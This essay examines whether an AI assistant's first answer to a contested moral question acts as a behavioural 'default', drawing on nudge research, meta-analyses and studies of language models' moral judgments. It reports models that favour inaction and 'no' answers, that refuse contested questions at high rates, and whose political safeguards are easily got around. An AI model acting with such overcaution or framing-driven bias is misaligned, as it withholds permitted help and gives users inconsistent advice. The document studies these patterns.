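# How an AI Assistant's First Answer Steers Users' Moral Judgments

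## What it means to call a first answer a default

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. People ask these programs moral questions, some of which are contested, meaning that informed and reasonable people disagree about the answer, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The person who asks may read only the start of the reply. Behavioural scientists use the word "default" for an outcome that people get unless they do something about it. To call an assistant's first answer a default is to claim that many people will end up with the view they met first because reaching another one takes effort.

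"Default" is one of several terms that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, which affects what people choose without changing the options. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, illustrate it with an invented school cafeteria where children eat more of whatever sits at eye level, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat, intentionally or not. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people while leaving every option open and easy to take. Moving the fruit to eye level is a nudge, but taking burgers off the menu or taxing them heavily is not. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, distinguish choice architecture, the setting in which people decide, from a nudge, a change someone makes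 to that setting in order to steer them. Thaler and colleagues define a default as "an option that will obtain if the chooser does nothing".

Pension enrolment is the usual example of a default. Under the older arrangement, new employees save nothing unless they fill in a form. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a contribution from the first pay cheque onwards unless the employee opts out. Both arrangements offer the same two options and differ only in what happens to people who do nothing. Sunstein (2012) reports in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* that participation rose dramatically when employers switched to automatic enrolment. Inertia partly explains the increase, as does the impression that the employer recommends the plan.

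### One question, four openings

Suppose that someone types "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and has told the assistant nothing about themselves or about the kind of reply they want. The reply might open with any of these:

- a verdict: "Yes, because animals suffer for a pleasure that most people could do without."
- a survey of views: "Some philosophers think that killing animals for food wrongs them, while others accept it if the animals have lived well."
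- a question back: "Are you thinking mainly of the animals, the climate or your own health?"
- a refusal: "That is a personal matter, and I don't take a position on it."

An assistant's default answer is what it says first when the user has given no instruction about viewpoint or form. It may be a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No", or a survey of different views. A survey is even-handed if it sets out the main opposing views fairly and endorses none of them. Some surveys fail this test because they cover both sides but give all the good arguments to one.

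Developers use "default" in nearly the same sense. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI says most of the document consists of guidelines that users and developers can override, along with default behaviours for various situations.

### Where the comparison is exact

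The term "default" applies almost literally to the assistant's reply. A person who asks about eating meat without requesting a particular kind of answer gets the kind that the developer's training and instructions produce, just as an employee who ignores the form gets the employer's plan. The assistant doesn't forbid other kinds of answers or charge extra for them, and the user can opt out by adding one sentence, such as a request for the best case on the other side.

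Defaults of this sort are also unavoidable. Thaler and colleagues point out that every decision has some rule for what happens if the person does nothing, and that the rule can call for a change, as when a chain saw with a dead man's switch stops after the user lets go. An assistant cannot avoid a default either, because refusing to discuss meat is also a first answer. A reader could easily take the refusal as a sign that the question has no answer worth looking for.

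Thaler and colleagues allow one exception, required choice, also called active choice. No box on the form is ticked in advance, and people must tick one to proceed. Illinois makes drivers say whether they wish to be organ donors before they can renew a licence, and 60% sign up, against a national average of 38%. An assistant comes closest to such a form when it answers with a question. The match is loose because the user can ignore the question, and because a question that mentions animals, climate and health already suggests which considerations are relevant.

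Sunstein calls a default rule impersonal when it treats everyone in a large group alike, and thinks such rules are a poor fit when people's situations differ in ways that matter. A verdict on eating meat that an assistant gives to every user is also impersonal, and because the question is contested, those users disagree about it. For pensions or insurance, Sunstein often prefers to personalise the default using each person's past choices. This looks much less appealing for moral questions, because it would mean telling people what they already think. Sunstein concedes that even in ordinary cases people learn nothing from personalised defaults, and that active choosing is better in this respect.

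### Where it strains

The term "default" becomes a problem when it refers to the view in the answer instead of the answer itself. In the pension case, an employee who does nothing has money taken from each pay cheque, even if they never opened the letter. But a moral answer takes effect only if the person comes to believe it or acts on it. Someone can read that eating meat is wrong, close the window and keep the view they arrived with, or still have no view. Strictly speaking, then, the default belief about meat is the user's own earlier belief, and the assistant's verdict is the alternative.

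The claim that first answers work like defaults rests on an assumption that the pension case doesn't need. It assumes that people tend to adopt an answer they read if they make no particular effort to examine it. Experiments would have to test this assumption, which could be false, or could hold for people who had never thought much about meat but not for vegetarians and cattle farmers.

A second difficulty comes from the nature of belief. In *Nudging for Judging that p*, the philosophers Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) replace "behaviour" with "belief" in a standard definition of a nudge. The definition requires that the influence leave the person's options in place and be easy to resist. They argue that neither condition has much point for beliefs, because people do not ordinarily choose what to believe. Overwhelming evidence can make a belief irresistible, but nobody would call supplying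 that evidence coercion.

A belief therefore has no opt-out form. The nearest substitute is the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's requirement that the person remain able to revise the belief in light of further evidence. Piedrahita and Vermaire discuss his account but reject it as a full definition. By Grundmann's standard, a reader of the verdict on meat stays free as long as a good opposing argument could still change their mind. This is separate from how little typing it takes to request that argument, and an assistant could do well on one and badly on the other.

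Piedrahita and Vermaire also count suspending judgment among the states of mind that a nudge can alter. By that standard, a survey of views or a refusal can also change a user's judgment, though both look harmless next to a verdict. For example, a person who was sure that eating meat is wrong may leave the conversation unsure.

Unlike an enrolment form, which contains no argument for saving, an assistant's verdict on eating meat usually comes with reasons. Piedrahita and Vermaire give the example of a person who casually takes out a new iPhone in front of a friend. The friend immediately believes that the person owns the phone. This mental process is as quick and shallow as any that nudges are said to exploit, but the friend has been shown good evidence. They conclude that speed is the wrong test. On their account, an influence on belief is a nudge to the extent that its effect does not come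 from giving the person reasons.

In the running example, two readers can reach the same view for different reasons. One reads that pigs feel pain, thinks it over and changes her mind, so the answer has persuaded her. The other adopts the view because it appeared at the top of the screen in a confident tone, and the word "default" fits this second case. A single reply can work in both ways at once, even on the same person. An experiment that compares people who read a verdict with people who read nothing does not distinguish between the two, which limits what it can show about defaults in particular, however large the effect.

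Writers disagree about what counts as a nudge. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff accept a broader usage, taken from Sunstein, in which merely informing people can be a nudge, as when a sign warns that a river is dangerous to swim in. On that usage, almost any answer about meat qualifies. But they also hold that a nudge has an aim, whereas Piedrahita and Vermaire think that people often nudge one another by accident. If an assistant's developers never thought about meat but its answers still lean one way, it would be nudging its users on Piedrahita and Vermaire's view, but only forming part of their choice architecture on Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's.

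### Judgment, belief and conduct

A moral answer can only have an effect through the people who read it, so it matters whether a study measures what they say right afterward, what they believe later, or what they do. The easiest to record is the judgment a person states right after the answer, for instance by rating how wrong eating meat is. The text is still fresh then, and some participants will be guessing what the researcher hopes to hear. To find out what people believe later, researchers have to ask them again after days or weeks, when they have forgotten the wording and perhaps talked to someone else. To measure conduct, researchers have to record what people then do, in this case what they buy and eat.

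People can state a judgment without acting on it, or change what they do without changing their judgment. Sunstein notes that people asked about green energy say they would choose it, but few do when they have to sign up for it. In two German communities that enrolled households automatically, well over 90% used it, against around 1% in other towns. He offers no firm explanation of the gap, but allows that the survey setting may produce somewhat artificial answers. Conversely, a canteen that serves the vegetarian dish to everyone who does not ask for meat could change many lunches without changing anyone's opinion about animals. Evidence that defaults alter choices is therefore not yet evidence that first answers alter moral judgments, and a change in stated judgment is weak evidence of a change in behavior.

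Even when a default acts directly on behaviour, its effect can be smaller over the long term than it first appears. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) returned to the pension example with data from nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from the first year of employment, as the early research suggests, they estimated an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. When they followed employees for longer and included what happened when people changed jobs, the estimated gain was 0.6%.

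Part of the shortfall came from employees hired under the old rules, who raised their contributions on their own and closed much of the gap. Another part came from departing employees, who cashed out 42% of their account balances. The sample of firms is small, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, and moral beliefs have no equivalent of cashing out an account, so there is no reason to expect first answers to fade at the same rate. The catching up by earlier employees is more suggestive. People who never saw the assistant's verdict on meat may come to the same view in some other way, in which case a difference that was real at first would be gone a year later.

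### Reading the numbers

Studies report their results on different scales, and researchers who want to compare them need a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

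If people who read a verdict against eating meat rate it 55 on average on a 0-to-100 scale of wrongness, people who read nothing rate it 45, and the standard deviation is 25, then the effect size d is 10/25, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels describe how large a shift is relative to the spread of opinion, not whether it matters.

Many studies record only a yes or a no, and so yield two percentages where the formula needs two averages. A common way round this is the arcsine conversion. With p1 and p2 as the proportions saying yes in the two groups, and angles in radians, the effect is

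2·arcsin(√p1) − 2·arcsin(√p2)

Suppose 60% of those who read the verdict say that eating meat is wrong, and 40% of those who read nothing say so. The conversion turns these percentages into 1.77 and 1.37, a difference of about 0.40, which researchers read on the same scale as d. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a given number of percentage points counts for more there than around 50%.

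In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 sets of data on defaults, using Cohen's d for amounts and an arcsine conversion for yes-or-no choices. This pooling, called meta-analysis, gives a steadier estimate than any single study can, but publication bias and heterogeneity can make it misleading. Publication bias occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be published, which makes the average of the published studies too high. Heterogeneity is real variation in the size of an effect from study to study, beyond what chance would produce. Jachimowicz and colleagues attributed about 98% of the variation among their results to heterogeneity, so their average is a poor guide to what any one default will do.

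## What assistants say first when asked a moral question

Two users who ask an assistant the same question, such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?", can get different answers, because the language model that generates its text picks each word partly at random. The assistant's default answer is therefore a pattern across many replies, in how often it takes a side and which side it takes.

People ask AI assistants moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) cites people's growing reliance on language models for moral decisions as a reason for the research. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) mentions users who ask whether to confront a friend or blow the whistle on wrongdoing. Such questions concern the user's own life, whereas many experiments use dilemmas that philosophers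 and psychologists wrote for other purposes.

### Measuring a default answer

Researchers ask the same question many times in separate conversations so that one reply cannot influence the next. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* sent 1,000 independent requests to each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, about trolley problems, in which one death would save five people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare, used ten requests per condition. The models it tested gave their most common rating in a median of 63% to 84% of tries, depending on the question. Random choice would give 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one. The same wording therefore tends to produce fairly steady judgments, although ChatGPT has given contradictory advice on a trolley problem.

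In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the models' judgments changed when they changed the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments do not hold up, because the way researchers had presented the options distorted the results.

Yes-or-no questions bring a further difficulty. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the view in question, because its training makes the word "no" more likely, or because "no" came last in the instructions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, starts to separate these by pairing two questions that ask for the same decision but reverse the meaning of "yes". Let p1 be the share of replies that support a course of action when "yes" supports it, and p2 the share that support it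 when "no" does. Then

stance = p1 + p2 − 1

bias = p1 − p2

The stance runs from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for) and isn't affected by a tendency to favor "yes" or "no". The bias is zero if reversing the question doesn't change the model's position, and negative if the model says "no" too often.

Here is an invented example. A researcher sends a model each of three prompts 100 times.

| Prompt | Replies |
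|---|---|
| "Is it wrong to eat meat? Answer yes or no." | 90 "no", 10 "yes" |
| "Is it acceptable to eat meat? Answer yes or no." | 30 "yes", 70 "no" |
| "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | 85 survey the main views, 9 call it acceptable, 6 call it wrong |

Someone who used only the first prompt would report that the model accepts meat-eating nine times out of ten, while someone who used only the second would report that it mostly opposes it. Combining the two gives a stance of 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2 and a bias of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so the model leans slightly towards accepting meat-eating and strongly towards answering "no". But most users never type "Answer yes or no". They send something like the third prompt, and 85 times out of 100 they get a survey of views that takes no side. Only the third prompt measures the default answer, because the other two specify the form of the answer.

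Huang also shows where wording matters most. He measures a model's leaning on each dilemma, θ, with rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions, and then fits the equation

support = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term m is the size of the pull from the wording, added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other, and s sets how gradually support rises as the leaning grows. Suppose that m and s are both 0.3. If the model has no leaning (θ = 0), support for the same course of action is 73% under one wording and 27% under the other. If it leans strongly (θ = 0.9), the figures are 98% and 88%. A model can therefore look consistent simply because the researcher chose questions on which it leans heavily one way.

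Free text avoids the trouble with answer words, but someone has to decide which replies take a side. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) collected ten open replies per item from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and had a second model rate each one as endorsing, ambivalent or challenging. On moral items, practical help counted as endorsement and refusal as a challenge. By that rule, a recipe for roast lamb would endorse eating meat, which is a broader definition of taking a side than most users would have. Huang had judges from two model families read free-text decisions, and the judges agreed on 99.3% of them. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to anything. Telling a hedge from a weak verdict is therefore the least certain part of the measurement, and counts of neutral answers depend on it.

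### How often assistants take a side

When models can avoid choosing, they do so often in some studies and rarely in others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked about preferences directly, the models chose one of these options between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to allocate a kidney among patients and included a coin flip as an option. The models rarely chose it and were much less indecisive than people. In a Penn State University account of this research, also titled *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) describes the models as unduly confident when there is no clear right answer.

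Of Huang's 23,035 free-text replies, 97.5% committed to one course of action, which is closer to the kidney results. But he prompted the model to state a decision, and his dilemmas describe situations in which somebody has to do one thing or the other, just as a kidney has to go to someone. Nobody has to act in order to answer "Is it wrong to eat meat?", so these high rates of commitment are weak evidence of how often an assistant volunteers a verdict on a general moral question.

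Many political questions are also moral questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how often models refused to take a position, in conversations with and without a stated user identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT refused 7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 92%, xAI's Grok 85% and Google's Gemma 100%. On Catalan independence, GPT never refused, while Claude refused 96% of the time and Grok 70%. But GPT, Claude and Grok all answered nearly every question about climate change and vaccine safety. Claude and Grok, at least, refused far more often on questions of value than on questions where the scientific evidence is strong.

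Assistants almost never refuse when the user asks for a piece of writing instead of a position. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested models from six companies on writing tasks about Swedish political issues, and only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs were refusals. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 2.9%, and Claude's was 0.9%. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the tasks included opinion pieces and social media posts, and that GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts. Yet GPT was the model most willing to answer on abortion, so a ranking of assistants by how opinionated they are would depend on the task the researcher set.

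Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most chatbots' safeguards against political answers are easy to get around. The two exceptions were Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. A user who asks once and a researcher who keeps pressing may therefore form opposite impressions of the same chatbot.

### The pull towards inaction and towards "no"

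When a model does take a side, it may be responding to how the question describes the situation. Cheung and colleagues tested for this in four studies. In the first, they put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. Dolan lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, as in assisted suicide or whistleblowing. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

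In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, a difference that altruism alone cannot explain.

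In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again favoured inaction, and most of them also favoured the answer "no", so rewording the question reversed their advice. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one example from 404 Media, a person is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The average gap between the two forms of question was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

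This complicates the comparison with a pension plan, where the employer sets one default for everybody. Here, users could unknowingly help set the default by how they phrase the question. Two people with the same roommate and the same decision to make could receive opposite advice because one asked about leaving and the other about staying.

### Whether newer models do the same

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the pull towards inaction on a larger set of cases. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The first version has the friend waiting for the driver's word, and asks whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" both times means that the deer goes on suffering in one version and dies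 quickly in the other. The only thing the two answers have in common is that the driver does nothing. Lee and colleagues counted such pairs as omission bias, and pairs of two "yes" answers as action bias. These are the results for five of the models across 218 scenarios:

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% |
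| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

A model that answered by coin toss would score 25% in both columns, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either number. GLM, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly lean towards inaction, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o do not. Cheung and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the choice of scenarios and scoring must explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. The deer test also cannot distinguish a model that favours inaction from one that has no view about acting but tends to answer "no", because inaction is always the "no" answer.

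Lee and colleagues had a model argue each scenario from five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept the scenarios where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On these, the five models in the table showed omission bias 16.6% of the time on average, compared with 7.5% on a random sample of all the usable scenarios. If the simulated disagreement is a fair guide to disagreement among real philosophers, the bias is more common on contested moral questions.

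The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in eight other models, whose average rate was 30%, by changing the instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the rate to 14%, and asking for a general moral principle first lowered it to 21%. But when the models had to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, the rate rose to 40%. The researchers suspect that once a model has opened with "no", the reasoning that follows tends to justify it. But the two instructions that reduced the bias also led the models to favour action in both versions more often.

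Chatbots also tend to lean towards existing arrangements on policy questions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes research in which six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in place, but about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was presented as a new proposal. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind.

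Assistants no longer favor "no" as uniformly as they did. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, on a scale where the largest possible bias is 1 in either direction. Most of this, −0.70, came from the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the options. Turning reasoning on moved the total 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of every type.

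Some newer models have the opposite tendency, which reversing the question does not detect. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied each label's meaning and position and the direction of the question. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but on this one it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, regardless of the question's direction. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same to a lesser degree. An auditor who only reversed the questions would have ranked Luna among the best models in the group.

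*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compares how often 16 models agree with "should" and "should not" versions of the same dilemmas. A consistent model's two rates of agreement add up to 100%. The total was 8 percentage points too low for American models and 16 points too high for Chinese models. It was 54 points too low for open-source models, which means they rejected both versions far too often. In 32% of the open-source replies that the researchers checked, the stated decision also conflicted with the reasons given for it, compared with 3% to 5% for the other two groups. Someone using a small free model is therefore more likely to get a verdict that the model's own reasons don't support.

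Models still have consistent leanings, but a single yes-or-no question is a poor way to find them. In Huang's data, decisions in free text closely matched the rating-scale results, with a median correlation of 0.87, and so did the yes-or-no answers once he had balanced out the wording.

### How far models agree

If every assistant gave the same first answer, a whole population would be steered the same way, and switching to another company's product would not help. Assistants do agree considerably on familiar dilemmas. Huang found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely agreed on how to rank dilemmas by how strongly they favour breaking a rule for the greater good. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, and its different ranking stayed the same however the question was asked. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers 52 models' decisions about whom a self-driving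 car should spare. The commercial models and the larger open ones were relatively close to human judgments in preferring people over animals and more lives over fewer. Updating a model changed its judgments, but did not always bring them closer to human ones.

Differences between models are easier to find outside life-and-death cases. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theory that people judge right and wrong by several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Models from different companies gave these concerns systematically different weights. Most gave more weight than American adults do to the concerns liberals stress and less to those conservatives stress. The larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The study used few questions, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

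In the Swedish study, five of the six models usually ended up near the country's political center. Grok deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports a similar spread on ethical dilemmas, with Claude seen as conscientious, Grok as obedient and GPT as pragmatic. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reports that asking models to reason explicitly about trolley problems often makes them more decisive and also makes them disagree more with one another.

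Different models can also leave out the same perspectives. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) reports that 14 tested models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, frequently omitted religious perspectives from their responses to ethical dilemmas. Counting how often assistants take a side does not measure the influence of these omissions. For example, a user who asks about assisted dying might get a survey of views with no verdict and never learn that many people object on religious grounds.

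### Where a default answer comes from

A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and picks up the moral opinions in it. The company then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, guide some of this training. Finally, whoever runs the assistant can add a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see.

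In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out which stage of training produced the biases. One had only learned from text, one had been fine-tuned as a chatbot, and a third, called Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the strong bias towards inaction and "no". This suggests that the biases come from the training that turns a model into an assistant, rather than from the original text or fine-tuning in general. The evidence covers only one family of models and these two biases. The research on moral foundations could not determine which stage of training made companies' models differ.

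Probably no one at these companies wanted an assistant that tells people neither to leave the call nor to stay on it. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. People who rate replies usually see one conversation at a time. A cautious "no" may look sensible whether the question is about leaving or about staying, and no rater sees both answers. Maier concludes that such ratings cannot reliably detect these inconsistencies, and that companies need systematic tests of the kind psychologists use.

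Some defaults are more deliberate. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the Swedish researchers, attributes Grok's unusual positions to its owner, Elon Musk, noting that Musk has said he wants the model to be more in line with his own views. A company can also decide that its assistant should refuse to take sides on abortion. The uneven refusal rates suggest, but do not prove on their own, that companies have decided this differently.

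System prompts make it even harder to trace where a default answer comes from. Huang tested the Claude and GPT models without one, but the app on a user's phone may add pages of instructions, so its default answer could differ from the one in his results. He also documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, so someone who asks about eating meat in March and again in June may get a different first answer from what appears to be the same assistant.

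## How much defaults change choices, and why

An assistant's first answer varies with the model, the wording of the question and the hidden instructions, but this variation matters little unless the answer influences the people who read it. Behavioural scientists have measured the effect of defaults since the 1990s, nearly always by counting what people choose on a form or a screen. Their results provide a first guess at how strongly an assistant's default answer influences users. Their explanations of why defaults work help to judge whether that guess holds for moral views, which people don't form by leaving a preselected option unchanged.

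### Opt-out against opt-in

The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues compared opt-out versions of a choice, like automatic enrolment in a pension, with opt-in versions, in which people get the option only if they ask. Its 58 data sets came from 35 articles and covered 73,675 people, more than half of them in a single trial of German households with an energy supplier. On average, opt-out versions raised uptake by d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data) from 0.53 to 0.83. When the researchers adjusted for similarities between results from the same article, the average dropped slightly, to 0.63. In the 38 data sets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

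That is a large effect for this field. For comparison, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite averages of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating and 0.31 for the effect of framing on risky choices.

The figure measures the distance between two opposite defaults, not between a default and no default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an experiment by Johnson and Goldstein that had all three conditions. Participants imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when non-donation was the default and 79% when the form had no default and people had to choose. On the arcsine scale, the two defaults are 0.86 apart, but the donation default is only 0.08 above the neutral form. Most of these people were willing to donate anyway, so the donation default could change far fewer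 people's choices than the non-donation default could.

The same would apply to an assistant's verdicts. Experiments should find a bigger gap between people told "yes" and people told "no" than between people told "yes" and people told nothing. The size of the second gap will depend on what people thought beforehand.

The results behind the 0.68 average varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default clearly backfired. Chance explains almost none of this variation. About 30% of it was between articles and 64% was between studies in the same article, so a single research team could get a strong effect in one study and a weak one in the next.

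### Three explanations

Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, by 0.73 on the scale of d, and smaller effects on environmental choices, by 0.47, though the latter difference fell just short of statistical significance. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold environmental preferences more firmly than product preferences, but they had no data on strength of preference to test this. Several other features made no detectable difference, including whether the study took place in a laboratory, whether real money was at stake, and whether the choice benefited the chooser or somebody else.

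The researchers then tested three proposed reasons why defaults work. The first is endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. The second is ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. The third is endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss.

Few of the original studies had measured these reasons in their participants. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore trained two coders, a graduate student and a research assistant, to read each study's description and judge how strongly each reason would have applied, given the study's design. The coders scored endorsement and ease from 0 to 2, and endowment as 0 or 1. Each extra point for endorsement was associated with a 0.32 larger effect, and the presence of endowment with a 0.31 larger effect. Ease had no detectable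 influence (−0.05). When the analysis included these scores, the environmental difference grew to −0.60 and became significant.

The estimated difference in default effect between no endorsement and full endorsement is 0.64, almost as large as the average default effect, but the evidence doesn't support that much precision. The coders were guessing what strangers had felt, and they agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease. The result for endowment was no longer statistically significant when the researchers calculated the margins of error differently. The features also weren't randomly assigned, so a design that scored high on endorsement may have differed from the others in ways the coders didn't record.

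The result for ease is weaker still, because the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this, as when Chile first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. Jachimowicz and colleagues had no studies with a contrast like that, so their null result doesn't show that effort is unimportant.

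Other studies give some support to the endorsement explanation, which is that people keep a default because they take it as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, who found that defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever set them. White and colleagues list a consumer study in which the default backfired among sceptical shoppers. Saving effort can't by itself explain either result.

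### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and since 2022 researchers have argued over whether the published evidence on nudges can be trusted. The argument began when *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average of d = 0.43. A reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022), reanalysed the same data and got 0.04.

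Their correction combines two ways of detecting missing studies. The first estimates how likely a result is to be published depending on its statistical significance. Suppose journals publish every significant positive result but only a quarter of the others. Suspiciously few published results will then fall just short of significance. A statistician can use that shortage to estimate the ratio, and then count each published insignificant result as four.

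The second way uses the precision of each study. Small studies are noisy, so they reach significance only when their estimate happens to be large. If journals favour significant results, small published studies will report bigger effects than large ones. The statistician fits a line through the results,

effect = b0 + b1 × standard error

where the standard error measures how imprecise a study is. The intercept b0 is the effect one would expect from a perfectly precise study. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.3 average 0.65 and studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.25, then b1 is 2 and b0 is only 0.05.

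Maier and colleagues fitted many models of both types, some of which assume the true average is exactly zero. They then averaged the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. They also repeated the analysis, keeping only the most precise estimate from each study with several results.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
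|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

Defaults belong to the "structure" group, along with other changes to how options are arranged. After the correction, the data for this group are about as probable if the average effect is zero as if it isn't, though in the version with the most precise estimates they favour a real effect by about three to one. For "information" nudges, the data favour an average effect of zero by 34 to one. This difference matters because an AI assistant's moral answer looks more like information than like a default, which determines what happens to people who do nothing.

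Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They too see little reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, but they name defaults as an exception.

#### Apples, oranges and pasta

Some critics reject the average, corrected or not. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choice, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more pasta on days when portions were 50% larger. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section of the menu. The researchers had expected this to discourage people from ordering them,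 so the minus sign is a matter of convention. If these were the only two studies, the average effect of nudging food choices would be 1.42, which would not help anyone design a menu.

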